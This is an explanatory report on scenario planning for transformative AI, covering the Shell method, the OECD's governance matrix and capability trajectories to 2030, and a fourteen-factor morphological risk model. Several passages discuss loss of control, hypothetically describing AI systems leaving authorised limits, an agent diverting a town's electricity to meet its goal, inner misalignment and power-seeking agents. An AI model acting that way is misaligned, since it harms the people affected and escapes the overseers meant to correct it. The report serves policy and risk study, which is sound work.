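# Scenario Frameworks for Transformative AI and the Loss of Governance Control

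## What scenario planning is, and what it means to lose governance control of AI

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with much confidence. Planners write a small set of scenarios, each a coherent description of one way the future could go, and then ask how a plan would fare in each. Companies, armies and governments have used this method since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, governments, think tanks and researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), because experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance, who will hold the most powerful systems and whether people will be able to direct them.

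A scenario writer supposes that something happens and works out the consequences. A forecaster, by contrast, states how likely an outcome is or gives a best guess at a number, and someone estimating a risk works out how probable and how costly a particular harm is, such as a house fire. Consider a government planning a ten-year programme to retrain office workers. Its officials can ask what the programme would be worth if AI did most office work within five years, without knowing how likely that is. If the programme would be worth nothing, they have learned something about it, even if the five-year case never happens. Planners call it stress testing when they check one policy in this way against each scenario in a set.

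Scenario planning still requires some judgments about probability. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, begins his post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) with the poor record of AI forecasting and offers scenarios as a complement to forecasting. ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) If a plan held up in every scenario, nobody would need to judge which scenario is likeliest, but most plans work in some scenarios and fail in others. Katzke accepts that somebody then has to judge which group is more likely. The exercise still reduces the number of things to forecast.

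### From RAND to Shell

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the American research institute RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's Hollywood acquaintances, suggested calling them "scenarios". *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) instead dates the start of scenario planning to RAND in the 1960s. The dates may differ because the earlier one refers to Kahn's first stories and the later one to the more formal method that followed.

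Pierre Wack brought the method into business. He had headed planning at Shell's French company, and from 1971 he and his colleague Ted Newland built up a scenario team at the group's headquarters. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explained why he had stopped trying to produce better forecasts. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will look like today. Their forecasts are right in stable years, so people come to trust them, but they miss the turning points, when planners need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the American economy growing by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

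Wack's first attempt at scenarios was a disappointment. In France he combined two unknowns, the supply of natural gas and the government's willingness to open up the oil market, to get four scenarios. Each pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, so managers couldn't use them. It helped to separate what was still uncertain from the future effects of what had already happened. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows of it can predict that the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later. Shell's planners applied the same reasoning to Iran. In all their 1971 scenarios, Iran's reserves would shrink fast relative to its output, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher production. During 1972 and early 1973, the planners warned that oil could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. Kleiner gives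 the 1975 price as $13.

People retell the story of Shell's scenarios because they came true, but prediction was never really their purpose, according to a Harvard Business Review history of the Shell team (2013). Kleiner points out that the company often ignored them, and lost heavily on investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped it avoid.

### Transformative AI and AGI

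Most AI scenarios center on one of two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than its capabilities, and that effect would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. The economist Anton Korinek requires that it can perform "any intellectual task a human being can perform". Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, in Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), use a less demanding definition, under which systems need only outperform people at most economically valuable work. On Google DeepMind's scale, "competent" AGI must outperform at least half of skilled adults. Two people who disagree about when AGI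 will arrive may therefore disagree mainly about what the term means.

The Convergence Analysis post that followed Katzke's gives three reasons for building scenarios around transformative AI rather than AGI. The term covers a wide range of futures while still having a fairly clear definition, it directs attention to society, and it doesn't assume a particular kind of machine. A dictatorship could use AI to defeat its rivals and make itself permanent, or a terrorist could use AI to design a plague, and either would transform the world with or without AGI. Scenarios that varied only the date of AGI could easily miss both.

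Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so nobody can confirm that a system qualifies on the day a laboratory finishes it. Convergence Analysis warns that the date a system is developed and the date it transforms society may differ. Planners who want early warning therefore still have to track what AI systems can do.

### Losing control of a machine, and losing control of the whole

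Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many scenarios trace it to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. Writers roughly agree on this much, but their definitions differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses a stricter definition in IST's *Q&A* (2026), where the model has left its authorised limits and a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. Apollo Research compared the definitions in use and found that some cover failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. *Signals in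 the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which is probably the most workable approach for writing scenarios.

Loss of governance control is the broader case, in which the institutions meant to govern AI can no longer steer AI systems or the people who control them.

Traffic illustrates the difference between losing control of an AI system and losing governance control of AI. If a car's brakes fail, its driver loses control of it. But a town can lose control of its traffic even when every car has perfect brakes, if the council cannot enforce a speed limit because one haulage firm owns most of the lorries, employs half the voters and can easily afford the fines. Conversely, the town can still govern its traffic after one car runs out of control, as long as the police can close the road and the manufacturer can recall the model.

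"Loss of governance control" is a working term for several problems that researchers discuss under other names, including power concentration, a large shift of economic, military or political power to a few states, companies or people. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues come closest to a theory of it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They observe that most writers mean losing control of the AI itself, and seldom ask whether people can still secure what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on specifying who has it and at what level. On this account, enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no AI system gains it. People might also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system.

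That definition fits the town and its lorries well, but it is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, in their sense, has existed for a long time, which makes it harder to say what advanced AI adds. The working term is narrower because it concerns only institutions and only AI.

Slow lawmaking is a milder problem than losing governance control. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *The closing window for AI governance* that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, will be difficult to amend and does not cover power concentration. A legislature in that position has fallen behind, but it has lost governance control only if it can no longer catch up when it tries.

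### From one factor to hundreds of combinations

Scenario writers have to choose what to vary. A critical uncertainty is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose course is unknown. Katzke orders the methods by how many critical uncertainties they handle at once.

The simplest scenario frameworks vary one uncertainty. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) varies when AGI arrives. In its business-as-usual case, AI automates some tasks and displaced workers move to jobs that are, on average, more productive. In the other two cases, AGI arrives within twenty years or within five, and machines can then do all human work. In an economic model Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, output grows much faster in both AGI cases, while wages rise at first and then collapse as the economy approaches AGI. Korinek says only that each case has a probability above 10 per cent, which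 is enough reason for a finance ministry to ignore none of them. He compares the approach to an investor's portfolio, and recommends testing taxes, social insurance and financial regulation against all three cases and reforming whatever fails.

The factor that distinguishes a set of scenarios can become outdated quickly. In 2023, Korinek treated the pace of technical progress as the main unknown. His slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (JVI, 2024), had already moved his fast case to three to five years. In December 2025, the International Monetary Fund held a scenario workshop with the research initiative he heads. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that both workshop scenarios assumed rapid technical progress and that participants varied how fast the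 economy adopts the technology.

The AI company Anthropic also varies a single factor, the difficulty of making AI safe, in the statement of its safety views that Katzke quotes. The company researches both how to make systems safer and how to measure how safe they are. Measurement is useful in all three of its scenarios, which is the sort of result a planner hopes for. If safety is easy, the measurements confirm it. In the intermediate case, both kinds of research are essential. In the pessimistic case, the safety techniques fail, and the company can use the measurements to convince others of this.

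Two factors produce a grid of scenarios. The common version, the two-axis matrix, combines the extremes of one uncertainty with the extremes of another, as Wack did in France. Katzke combines Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty to get nine scenarios. He does this because factors interact. For example, the difficulty of safety can change which AGI date is better. AGI in twenty years leaves more time to prepare than AGI in five, so it looks better when timelines are considered alone. But if safety turns out to be easy, AGI may do more good than harm, and the earlier date could be better.

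The number of scenarios grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield asked whether EU competition law could still restrain AI developers under different conditions. In the longer paper that Katzke reviews, four of their factors take three values each: the main input to progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of developers. A fifth, the nature of the developers and the relations between them, takes six, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need 81 hours to assess this one branch of law, and another three-valued factor would raise that to 243 hours. Katzke puts the practical limit for this kind of reasoning at about four to six factors.

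In their Verfassungsblog post, Hua and Belfield consider each factor separately and reach useful conclusions. Fast development weakens enforcement, because a fine that arrives years later cannot bring back competitors who have left the market. Market power is easier to prove when a single developer dominates. A developer that is a state, or has ties to one, may escape the law by claiming sovereign immunity. But if the dominant developer is also a state or tied to one, the easiest case to prosecute may become one that the courts cannot hear. That looks much like a loss of governance control, and it can be missed when each factor is analysed separately.

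Beyond this size, researchers need a systematic way to narrow down the combinations or link the factors. In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the possible states of many factors and discards inconsistent combinations. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Sam Clarke and colleagues, uses a diagram to link 26 factors that affect the chance of catastrophe, each broken into smaller ones. An analyst can enter a policy as a change to one factor and trace its effect on the risk. Katzke values that directness but doubts that a causal diagram can be accurate for events so complex and unprecedented.

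### Paths to catastrophe and paths that avoid it

Planners who use scenarios also need a way to judge how well a plan does in them. Katzke suggests judging it against threat models, theories of victory, or both. A threat model describes a catastrophe and the path that leads to it, and the planner asks whether the plan blocks that path. A familiar list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues consists of malicious use, an AI race, failures inside organisations and rogue AI. Katzke counts permanent disempowerment and dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction, so a world in which a few people control AI beyond the reach of any institution could count as one even if everyone survived.

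Threat models are hard to use because it is unclear which of their paths lead to permanent disaster, and because smaller disasters could make larger ones more or less likely. Widespread AI-generated falsehoods might weaken a society's ability to respond to worse dangers, while an AI accident might frighten governments into acting in time.

A theory of victory describes a good outcome and a path to it. Katzke expects such theories to be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. He also notes that far fewer people have written any. A later Convergence Analysis post calls the outcome "existential security", meaning that the risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. Some routes to it, such as strong international regulation, give planners something to work on in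 many scenarios. Others work only if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, so a planner who relies on one of them is implicitly forecasting that it will be.

Katzke adds that a victory has to last. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63 per cent over a century, so he wants the yearly risk to keep falling. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* objected that a constant risk would be acceptable if it were low enough, such as one failure in many millions of years, and Katzke agreed. He also allows that planners may at first have to settle for something less durable, to gain time to find a better solution.

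## Two OECD exercises: a two-axis matrix and four rates of progress

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has produced two sets of AI scenarios. In 2024 it used a two-axis matrix to sort the ways the world might govern AI, and in 2026 it published four paths that AI development might take to 2030.

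### How planners make a two-axis matrix

Planners begin by listing the driving forces, which are the factors that could affect the outcome. A health ministry that wants to know how AI will change its hospitals over the next ten years might list population ageing, the price of computing, the reliability of AI that reads scans, the number of companies selling it, medical negligence law, the supply of nurses and patients' trust.

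The planners then rank each force by how much it matters and, separately, by how uncertain it is. Ageing matters a great deal, but the ministry can predict it fairly well because everyone who will be seventy in ten years is sixty now. It goes into every scenario, like the rain on the upper Ganges in Wack's example. The price of computing may be hard to predict, but it matters little if hospitals spend most of their money on wages. The planners choose two forces that rank high on both counts. Suppose the ministry picks the reliability of the AI and the number of companies selling it.

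Each axis needs two named extremes. "High" and "low" are too vague to build a story on, so the ministry might contrast an AI that reads scans better than any consultant with one whose results a doctor always has to check. The extremes of the other axis might be that one company supplies every hospital and that hospitals can switch supplier within a month. Crossing the axes gives four combinations.

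The last step is to write a story for each combination, starting from today and showing how the world got there. In the story where the AI is excellent and only one company sells it, the ministry might close its training courses for radiologists in year four. In year eight the company doubles its price, and nobody is left who can do the work without the AI. The ministry can then stress test its real plans against each story, and see that keeping the courses open looks wasteful in one but prudent in another.

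Choosing the pair takes most of the judgement. Seven forces make 21 possible pairs, and each would prepare the ministry for a different set of futures.

### Safety and inclusion: the 2024 matrix

The OECD started from a much longer list than the ministry's. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a survey, begun in August 2023, that covered 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's foresight unit explained how staff would use the results to create scenarios.

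The OECD's Global Strategy Group used the matrix to structure its meeting on 15 and 16 October 2024, which Canada and Greece co-chaired. The OECD (2024) reports that participants gave particular attention to emerging and developing economies. Countries applying for membership, other non-members, business and trade unions joined the first part, on global AI governance. The second part, for members, covered what the OECD itself should do. Everyone spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

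The OECD (2024) took its two axes from the main strands of the global policy debate. One is safety and responsibility, the other is inclusion and access, and a global governance system can give more or less priority to each. In the ideal future, the system achieves both, so people can trust AI and everyone benefits from it. In the second, it puts safety first and inclusion suffers. For example, licences might be so strict that only the largest companies can afford them, while poorer countries have to rent whatever systems those companies offer. In the third, it puts inclusion first and safety suffers. Almost anyone could then use and modify powerful systems, including people who want to commit fraud or build weapons. In the worst future, the system achieves neither goal, and a few owners might run unsafe AI whose accidents harm everyone else.

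Participants discussed two themes across all four futures. The first was what AI could do for sustainable development, the environment, productivity, work and social cohesion. The second was how to keep markets competitive and manage shifts in global power. The exercise therefore treats power concentration as a topic to discuss in each future rather than a factor that determines which future arrives. A planner who thinks a few companies or states will determine how safe and how accessible AI becomes would probably have made power concentration an axis.

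### Where four boxes mislead

Safe AI for everyone is plainly better than unsafe AI for a few, so most of the useful argument is about the other two corners of the matrix, where people have to say what they would give up. Some governments would accept slower access in return for safety, and others would regard that as a way to keep them poor.

Another problem with the axes is that a critical uncertainty is normally something the planner cannot control, but governments together choose how much priority global rules give to safety. Testing a proposed safety law against a future in which governments neglected safety cannot show them whether the law would work, because in that future it was never passed. The objection is weaker for a country such as Kenya, which cannot set the priorities of the global system, so a meeting about emerging and developing economies had good reason to treat those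 priorities as uncertain. A matrix with an ideal corner also suits backcasting, in which planners choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

A two-axis grid gives all four futures equal space, even if some are much more likely than others. Each future would have a 25 per cent chance if the axes were independent and both ends of each axis were equally likely. But the same cause may affect both axes. Suppose that competent, well-funded regulators tend to deliver both safety and access, and weak ones neither, so that the world ends up high on both or low on both nine times in ten. If both ends of each axis are still equally likely, the best and worst futures have a 45 per cent chance each and the mixed futures 5 per cent each. A meeting that gives all four equal time would then spend half of it on the two mixed futures, which have a combined chance of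 10 per cent.

The correlation could also be negative. Keeping the most powerful models away from the public might make AI both safer and less accessible, which would make the mixed futures the likely ones. The OECD's description of those futures, with one goal gaining at the other's expense, is closer to this view. Planners can at least check for a correlation before they draw the grid. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review cross-impact analysis, in which analysts gather expert forecasts about how events correlate. They want companies to combine several such techniques.

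Extremes are also often less likely than the middle. Suppose each axis has a 20 per cent chance of ending near each extreme and a 60 per cent chance of ending somewhere between. If the axes are independent, the combined chance of ending in one of the four corners is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The most likely outcome is a moderately safe and moderately inclusive world, which none of the four stories describes. Planners could add a fifth, middling scenario, but readers may then treat it as the forecast and ignore the rest. Extreme scenarios are still useful for finding out where a plan would fail, but they are a poor basis for next year's budget.

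The matrix omits AI capability, which can matter more than either axis. Wide access to AI that drafts letters carries few dangers, but wide access to AI that can design a plague could kill millions of people. The inclusive but less safe future is therefore tolerable or catastrophic depending on how capable AI has become. The Centre for Future Generations addresses this omission by using speed and concentration as its axes, though any pair of axes leaves something out.

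One strength of the format is that people can remember four futures and argue about them. The OECD had a day and a half with the delegations. If twelve hours of that were for discussion, each future could have three. Delegates can also explain what is wrong with one corner of the matrix more easily than they could with a model of 26 linked factors. The OECD says the discussions produced "actionable insights" and helped shape its strategic direction in AI, but this is its own assessment and is too general to show which decisions the scenarios changed.

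### Four paths to 2030

Hobbs also drafted the OECD's next exercise, which covers the factor missing from the grid. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents trajectory scenarios, which differ in how one quantity changes over time, in this case the capability of the best AI systems. The team reviewed the research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine technical experts, and the OECD's expert group reviewed the drafts. The evidence runs to October 2025. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and the OECD published it as a working paper that does not represent its official views.

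The paper describes capability using the OECD's nine indicators, which cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each is scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all of them. The paper also estimates the longest tasks AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long they take a human expert.

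| Path | How the length of tasks grows | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Language | Problem solving | Memory and learning | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
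| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025 but are easier to use. They have broad knowledge but sometimes invent facts and lose track during long tasks, so people have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. If progress slows, invented facts become rarer and AI can handle well-defined work that would take a person hours or days. A person still sets out the task and reviews important decisions.

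If progress continues, AI completes many professional projects that would take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. People give it general directions and limits. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, learns on the job and works towards broad strategic goals that it can revise as circumstances change. Robots still trail people in most roles, except those they were designed for.

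Hobbs and colleagues give a precedent for each path. Airliners became faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. These examples show that all four paths occur, but they don't help much in deciding which one AI will follow.

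The four main paths assume that different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants, two for each path, relax this assumption. On the path where progress continues, AI in one variant might be able to finish long tasks but not learn anything lasting from them. In the other, it might stay purely digital, with physical skills as weak as in 2024, so a government would have far more reason to retrain accountants than plumbers.

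AGI is a variant of the accelerating path in which AI reaches human level on all nine indicators, including robotics. Korinek's definition covers only intellectual tasks, so the main accelerating path might already count as AGI under it. In a final variant, superintelligence, AI exceeds human level on all but the two physical indicators.

### What the extrapolations assume

The task lengths come from METR, a research organisation that tests which tasks AI can complete and how long they take skilled people. Hobbs and colleagues start from software tasks of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. This allows eight doublings between October 2025 and mid-2030, bringing the task length to 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days of 24 hours each. Someone working 40 hours a week would need more than fourteen weeks, so the paper's description of this path as projects lasting about a month seems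 rather modest. On the slowing path, the same period allows fewer than five doublings, and tasks reach only two 24-hour days.

The accelerating path is very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time for task length is assumed to shrink. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so task length would in theory become infinite in 2031. With a 30 per cent reduction the limit comes after 23 months, and with 3 per cent after more than nineteen years. Nobody has measured the reduction, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary. They estimate that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30 per cent and in 2034 with 3 per cent. They stop every extrapolation at a task length of one month because they think task length is no longer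 a useful measure of capability beyond that.

The stalled path has the opposite weakness. Its ceiling for software is 274 minutes, which the paper rounds down to four hours. That is one doubling above the starting point of 137 minutes, so AI would reach it in seven months on the existing trend. AI had already passed it in METR's measurements by the end of 2025, before the paper appeared, so anyone using this path now would need to set the plateau higher. This is compatible with the paper, which allows that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stall.

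Progress also differs greatly between kinds of work. In 2025, AI could complete desktop computer tasks that take a person no more than about two minutes, but that length was doubling every four months. In the scenarios for 2030, it is three minutes if progress stalls and over a month if progress continues. For self-driving cars, the time between human interventions was doubling only every twenty months, and it reaches about a day by 2030 even if progress accelerates. Most of these trends are based on less data than the trend for software.

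### Reasons to expect one path or another

Developers have made AI more capable mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Estimates cited by Hobbs and colleagues suggest this growth could continue to 2030, when one training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. That run would draw about 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of what all American data centres were drawing when the estimate appeared. Investors have to keep paying for this growth, and they may stop if larger models turn out only slightly better.

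Better methods could make up for some of that. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason step by step by rewarding them for correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If the skill carries over to less well-defined problems, progress will probably continue. If not, AI may become excellent at mathematics but remain unable to manage a small office.

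The accelerating path depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI development. The paper cites conflicting evidence. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks in the same time, and another trial found a gain of about 30 per cent. A further trial found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent when they worked in their own areas of expertise, although they believed it had made them faster. All of these trials tested assistants that help a programmer, so they don't show what would happen if AI did most of the research itself. Even then, a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit progress.

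The nine experts mostly expected something between the slowing and continuing paths, but all of them found a wide range plausible. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was possible, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Two of the four scenarios are therefore close to what the experts mostly expected, which would not be true of a matrix made only of extremes. Hobbs and colleagues decline to say which scenario is most likely, so a finance ministry that cannot prepare equally for all four will have to judge that for itself. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has three similar trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and no separate scenario for a stall.

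The same range reached a wider audience through the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a notice on the web page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD describes its four scenarios as "empirical foresight" for the review's safety assessment. Such an assessment needs a range of scenarios because a safeguard that suits systems doing four-hour tasks may be useless against systems doing month-long ones. The OECD scenarios and the review are not independent, since Bengio was one of the nine experts, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the review's writing team for its input. The span from plateau to acceleration that appears in both therefore counts as roughly one judgement.

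### Where a loss of control would fit

The OECD's two exercises cover mostly different parts of the subject. The 2024 matrix varies the priorities of the governance system, and AI changes only as a result. Hobbs and colleagues vary the rate of AI progress and refer readers to the OECD's 2024 background paper for ownership, regulation and geopolitics. They still include policy as a cause, since a government could stall AI on purpose or by accident. They also mention, in a single clause, that technology might advance faster than institutions adapt.

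Neither framework can represent a loss of control as it develops. The matrix sorts futures by what the governance system prioritises and achieves. Its worst corner covers any future with neither safety nor inclusion, whether governments did not care about these goals or cared but companies ignored them. Only the second case is a loss of governance control, and it calls for stronger enforcement, while the first calls for persuasion.

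The 2026 paths come closer. In the stalled path, people check each result. With faster progress, they move to setting general limits and then, in the accelerating path, to working alongside systems that revise their own goals. Some of the experts pointed out that how much people are involved is partly a design choice, so more capable systems need not be less supervised. But the accelerating scenario doesn't cover what happens when a system revises a goal in a way its operators dislike and they try to change it back.

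A planner could cross the two sets, as Katzke did with Korinek's timelines and Anthropic's levels of difficulty, and get sixteen combinations. In one of them, governments put safety first and progress continues without accelerating. If legislators need three years to pass a law, roughly what the EU needed for its AI Act, then by the time they finish, AI can complete software tasks about 35 times as long as those it could complete when they began. Even governments that put safety first may therefore end up with a law that describes systems nobody uses any more.

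## A fourteen-factor model of AI risk by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey

Crossing the two OECD sets gives sixteen combinations, few enough for one person to read. A dozen factors can give millions, which morphological analysis makes manageable by discarding those that are internally inconsistent.

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1940s and applied it to subjects as varied as telescopes and the law of outer space. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, describe his 1962 study of engines, which had six factors with 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 states, giving 576 possible types of engine. Zwicky wanted to consider every combination because even a strange one might turn out to be good.

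This becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, credits Russell Rhyne and Ute von Reibnitz with independently finding a shortcut, which he calls cross-consistency assessment. The analyst compares states two at a time and discards every combination containing a pair that cannot both hold.

### Three factors with two states each

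Suppose a regulator wants scenarios for the most capable AI system of the next decade. One company or several might have the system, it might be private or free for anyone to download, and inspectors might check every copy or none. These three factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

The regulator's staff compare the states in pairs and find two incompatible pairs. If anyone can download the system, it is logically impossible for only one company to have it. Inspectors also cannot check every copy in practice, because copies will be on private computers all over the world.

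| Who has the system | Access | Inspection | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Private | Every copy | Yes |
| One company | Private | None | Yes |
| One company | Anyone can download it | Every copy | No, for both reasons |
| One company | Anyone can download it | None | No, others have it too |
| Several companies | Private | Every copy | Yes |
| Several companies | Private | None | Yes |
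| Several companies | Anyone can download it | Every copy | No, inspectors cannot find every copy |
| Several companies | Anyone can download it | None | Yes |

Five combinations remain. The staff can fix one factor and see which options remain for the others. If anyone can download the system, only one combination is left, and it does not include inspection. A regulator that relies on inspection would want to know this before the system is released.

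The shortcut saves no work here, because there are twelve pairs to compare and only eight combinations. It saves work in larger models, where the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. With N factors of v states each, there are v^N combinations and ½N(N − 1)v² pairs. Nine factors with four states each give 262,144 combinations and 576 pairs.

In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, the check left 45 of the 2,304 combinations in the part that Ritchey reproduces. One rejected pair combined a policy under which all citizens take the same risk with a policy of giving no region priority. The two conflict because an enemy would bomb the big cities first, so people there would need more protection to face the same risk as everyone else.

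Ritchey (2015) reports in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that between 1 and 10 per cent of combinations survive in most models. Models of the distant future often keep far more, because it is hard to be sure that something will still be impossible in thirty years. Ritchey also lets analysts reject a pair because they find it unacceptable. That makes sense for a government designing its own policy, but not for a study of risk, which has to include unacceptable outcomes that could happen. The UK government used morphological analysis for its *AI Scenarios 2030*, and the Centre for Future Generations used it with nine yes-or-no factors.

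### Fourteen dimensions and fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI on a much larger scale. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They consulted specialists and the research literature to choose 14 factors, called dimensions, and the states of each, called conditions. They sorted the dimensions into three classes: technological transitions (how AI develops and spreads), socio-technical ecology (competition and the main dangers), and control measures (safety techniques and governance). They also put the developer and its location in the control class, mainly for convenience.

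| Class | Dimension | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability | Much as in 2022; moderate; an ecology of interacting systems; human-level AGI | 4 |
| Technological transitions | Speed of transition | Slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; fast | 4 |
| Technological transitions | Diffusion | Open to anyone; leading companies in several countries; one laboratory or state programme | 3 |
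| Technological transitions | Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40; over 40 | 3 |
| Technological transitions | Accelerant | Better use of existing computing power; a new insight; physical embodiment or new data | 3 |
| Technological transitions | AI paradigm | Current methods; new methods; a hybrid | 3 |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopolies; arms race | 4 |
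| Socio-technical ecology | Main class of risk | Misuse; failures; structural | 3 |
| Socio-technical ecology | Main technical risk | Wrong goals; power-seeking; inner misalignment | 3 |
| Control measures | Safety techniques | Current ones suffice; new ones needed; a different one for each system | 3 |
| Control measures | International governance | Weak; moderate; strong | 3 |
| Control measures | Safety governance among companies | Declines; moderate; strengthens | 3 |
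| Control measures | Developer | Coalition of states; one country; company or other institution; individual | 4 |
| Control measures | Location | United States and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America | 3 |

Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 combinations. At ten minutes each, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 1,200 years to assess them all. Kilian and colleagues say there are 47 conditions, and in places 42, but the numbers they multiply add up to 46. This small discrepancy matters when checking what they did with the pairs.

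### Four classes of risk

Before turning to scenarios, Kilian and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents, agential risks and structural risks.

Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance to forge videos or speed up cyberattacks. An accident is an unintended failure that could in principle be blamed on the system or its developer.

Agential risks come from AI agents, which independently act on their surroundings to reach a goal. An agent may pursue the wrong goal or pursue the right one in a harmful way. In one of the study's examples, an AI that manages the power supply of two towns diverts electricity from a third because nobody told it not to. Inner misalignment is harder to catch because the system seems to learn the right goal in training but actually learns a substitute, and the difference appears only once the system is in use.

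Structural risks arise when AI changes the society around it, even if every system works and nobody intends harm. For example, if governments start to doubt the computers their nuclear weapons depend on, deterrence becomes less stable even though no weapon has misfired. This class of risk is the closest of the four to a loss of governance control. Kilian and colleagues see the greatest potential for disaster where structural and agential risks combine, such as when AI agents seek power after AI has already weakened institutions.

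Their survey asked about only three classes, combining accidents and agential risks as "failures", so respondents could not say which of the two they thought more likely to dominate. A separate dimension, on the main technical risk, captures part of the difference between them.

### What the experts rated

In an ordinary morphological study, a facilitator takes a small group of specialists through the pairs and records their reasons for each judgement. Kilian and colleagues thought AI was too contentious for one group, so they ran an anonymous survey instead. They approached university groups, AI companies with safety teams, existential risk organisations and published researchers. They also recruited at conferences and on internet forums, including with a LessWrong post, *AI Alternative Futures*.

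Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security if it occurred. The likelihood questions received 79 responses and the impact questions only 42, apparently because many experts found impact harder to judge.

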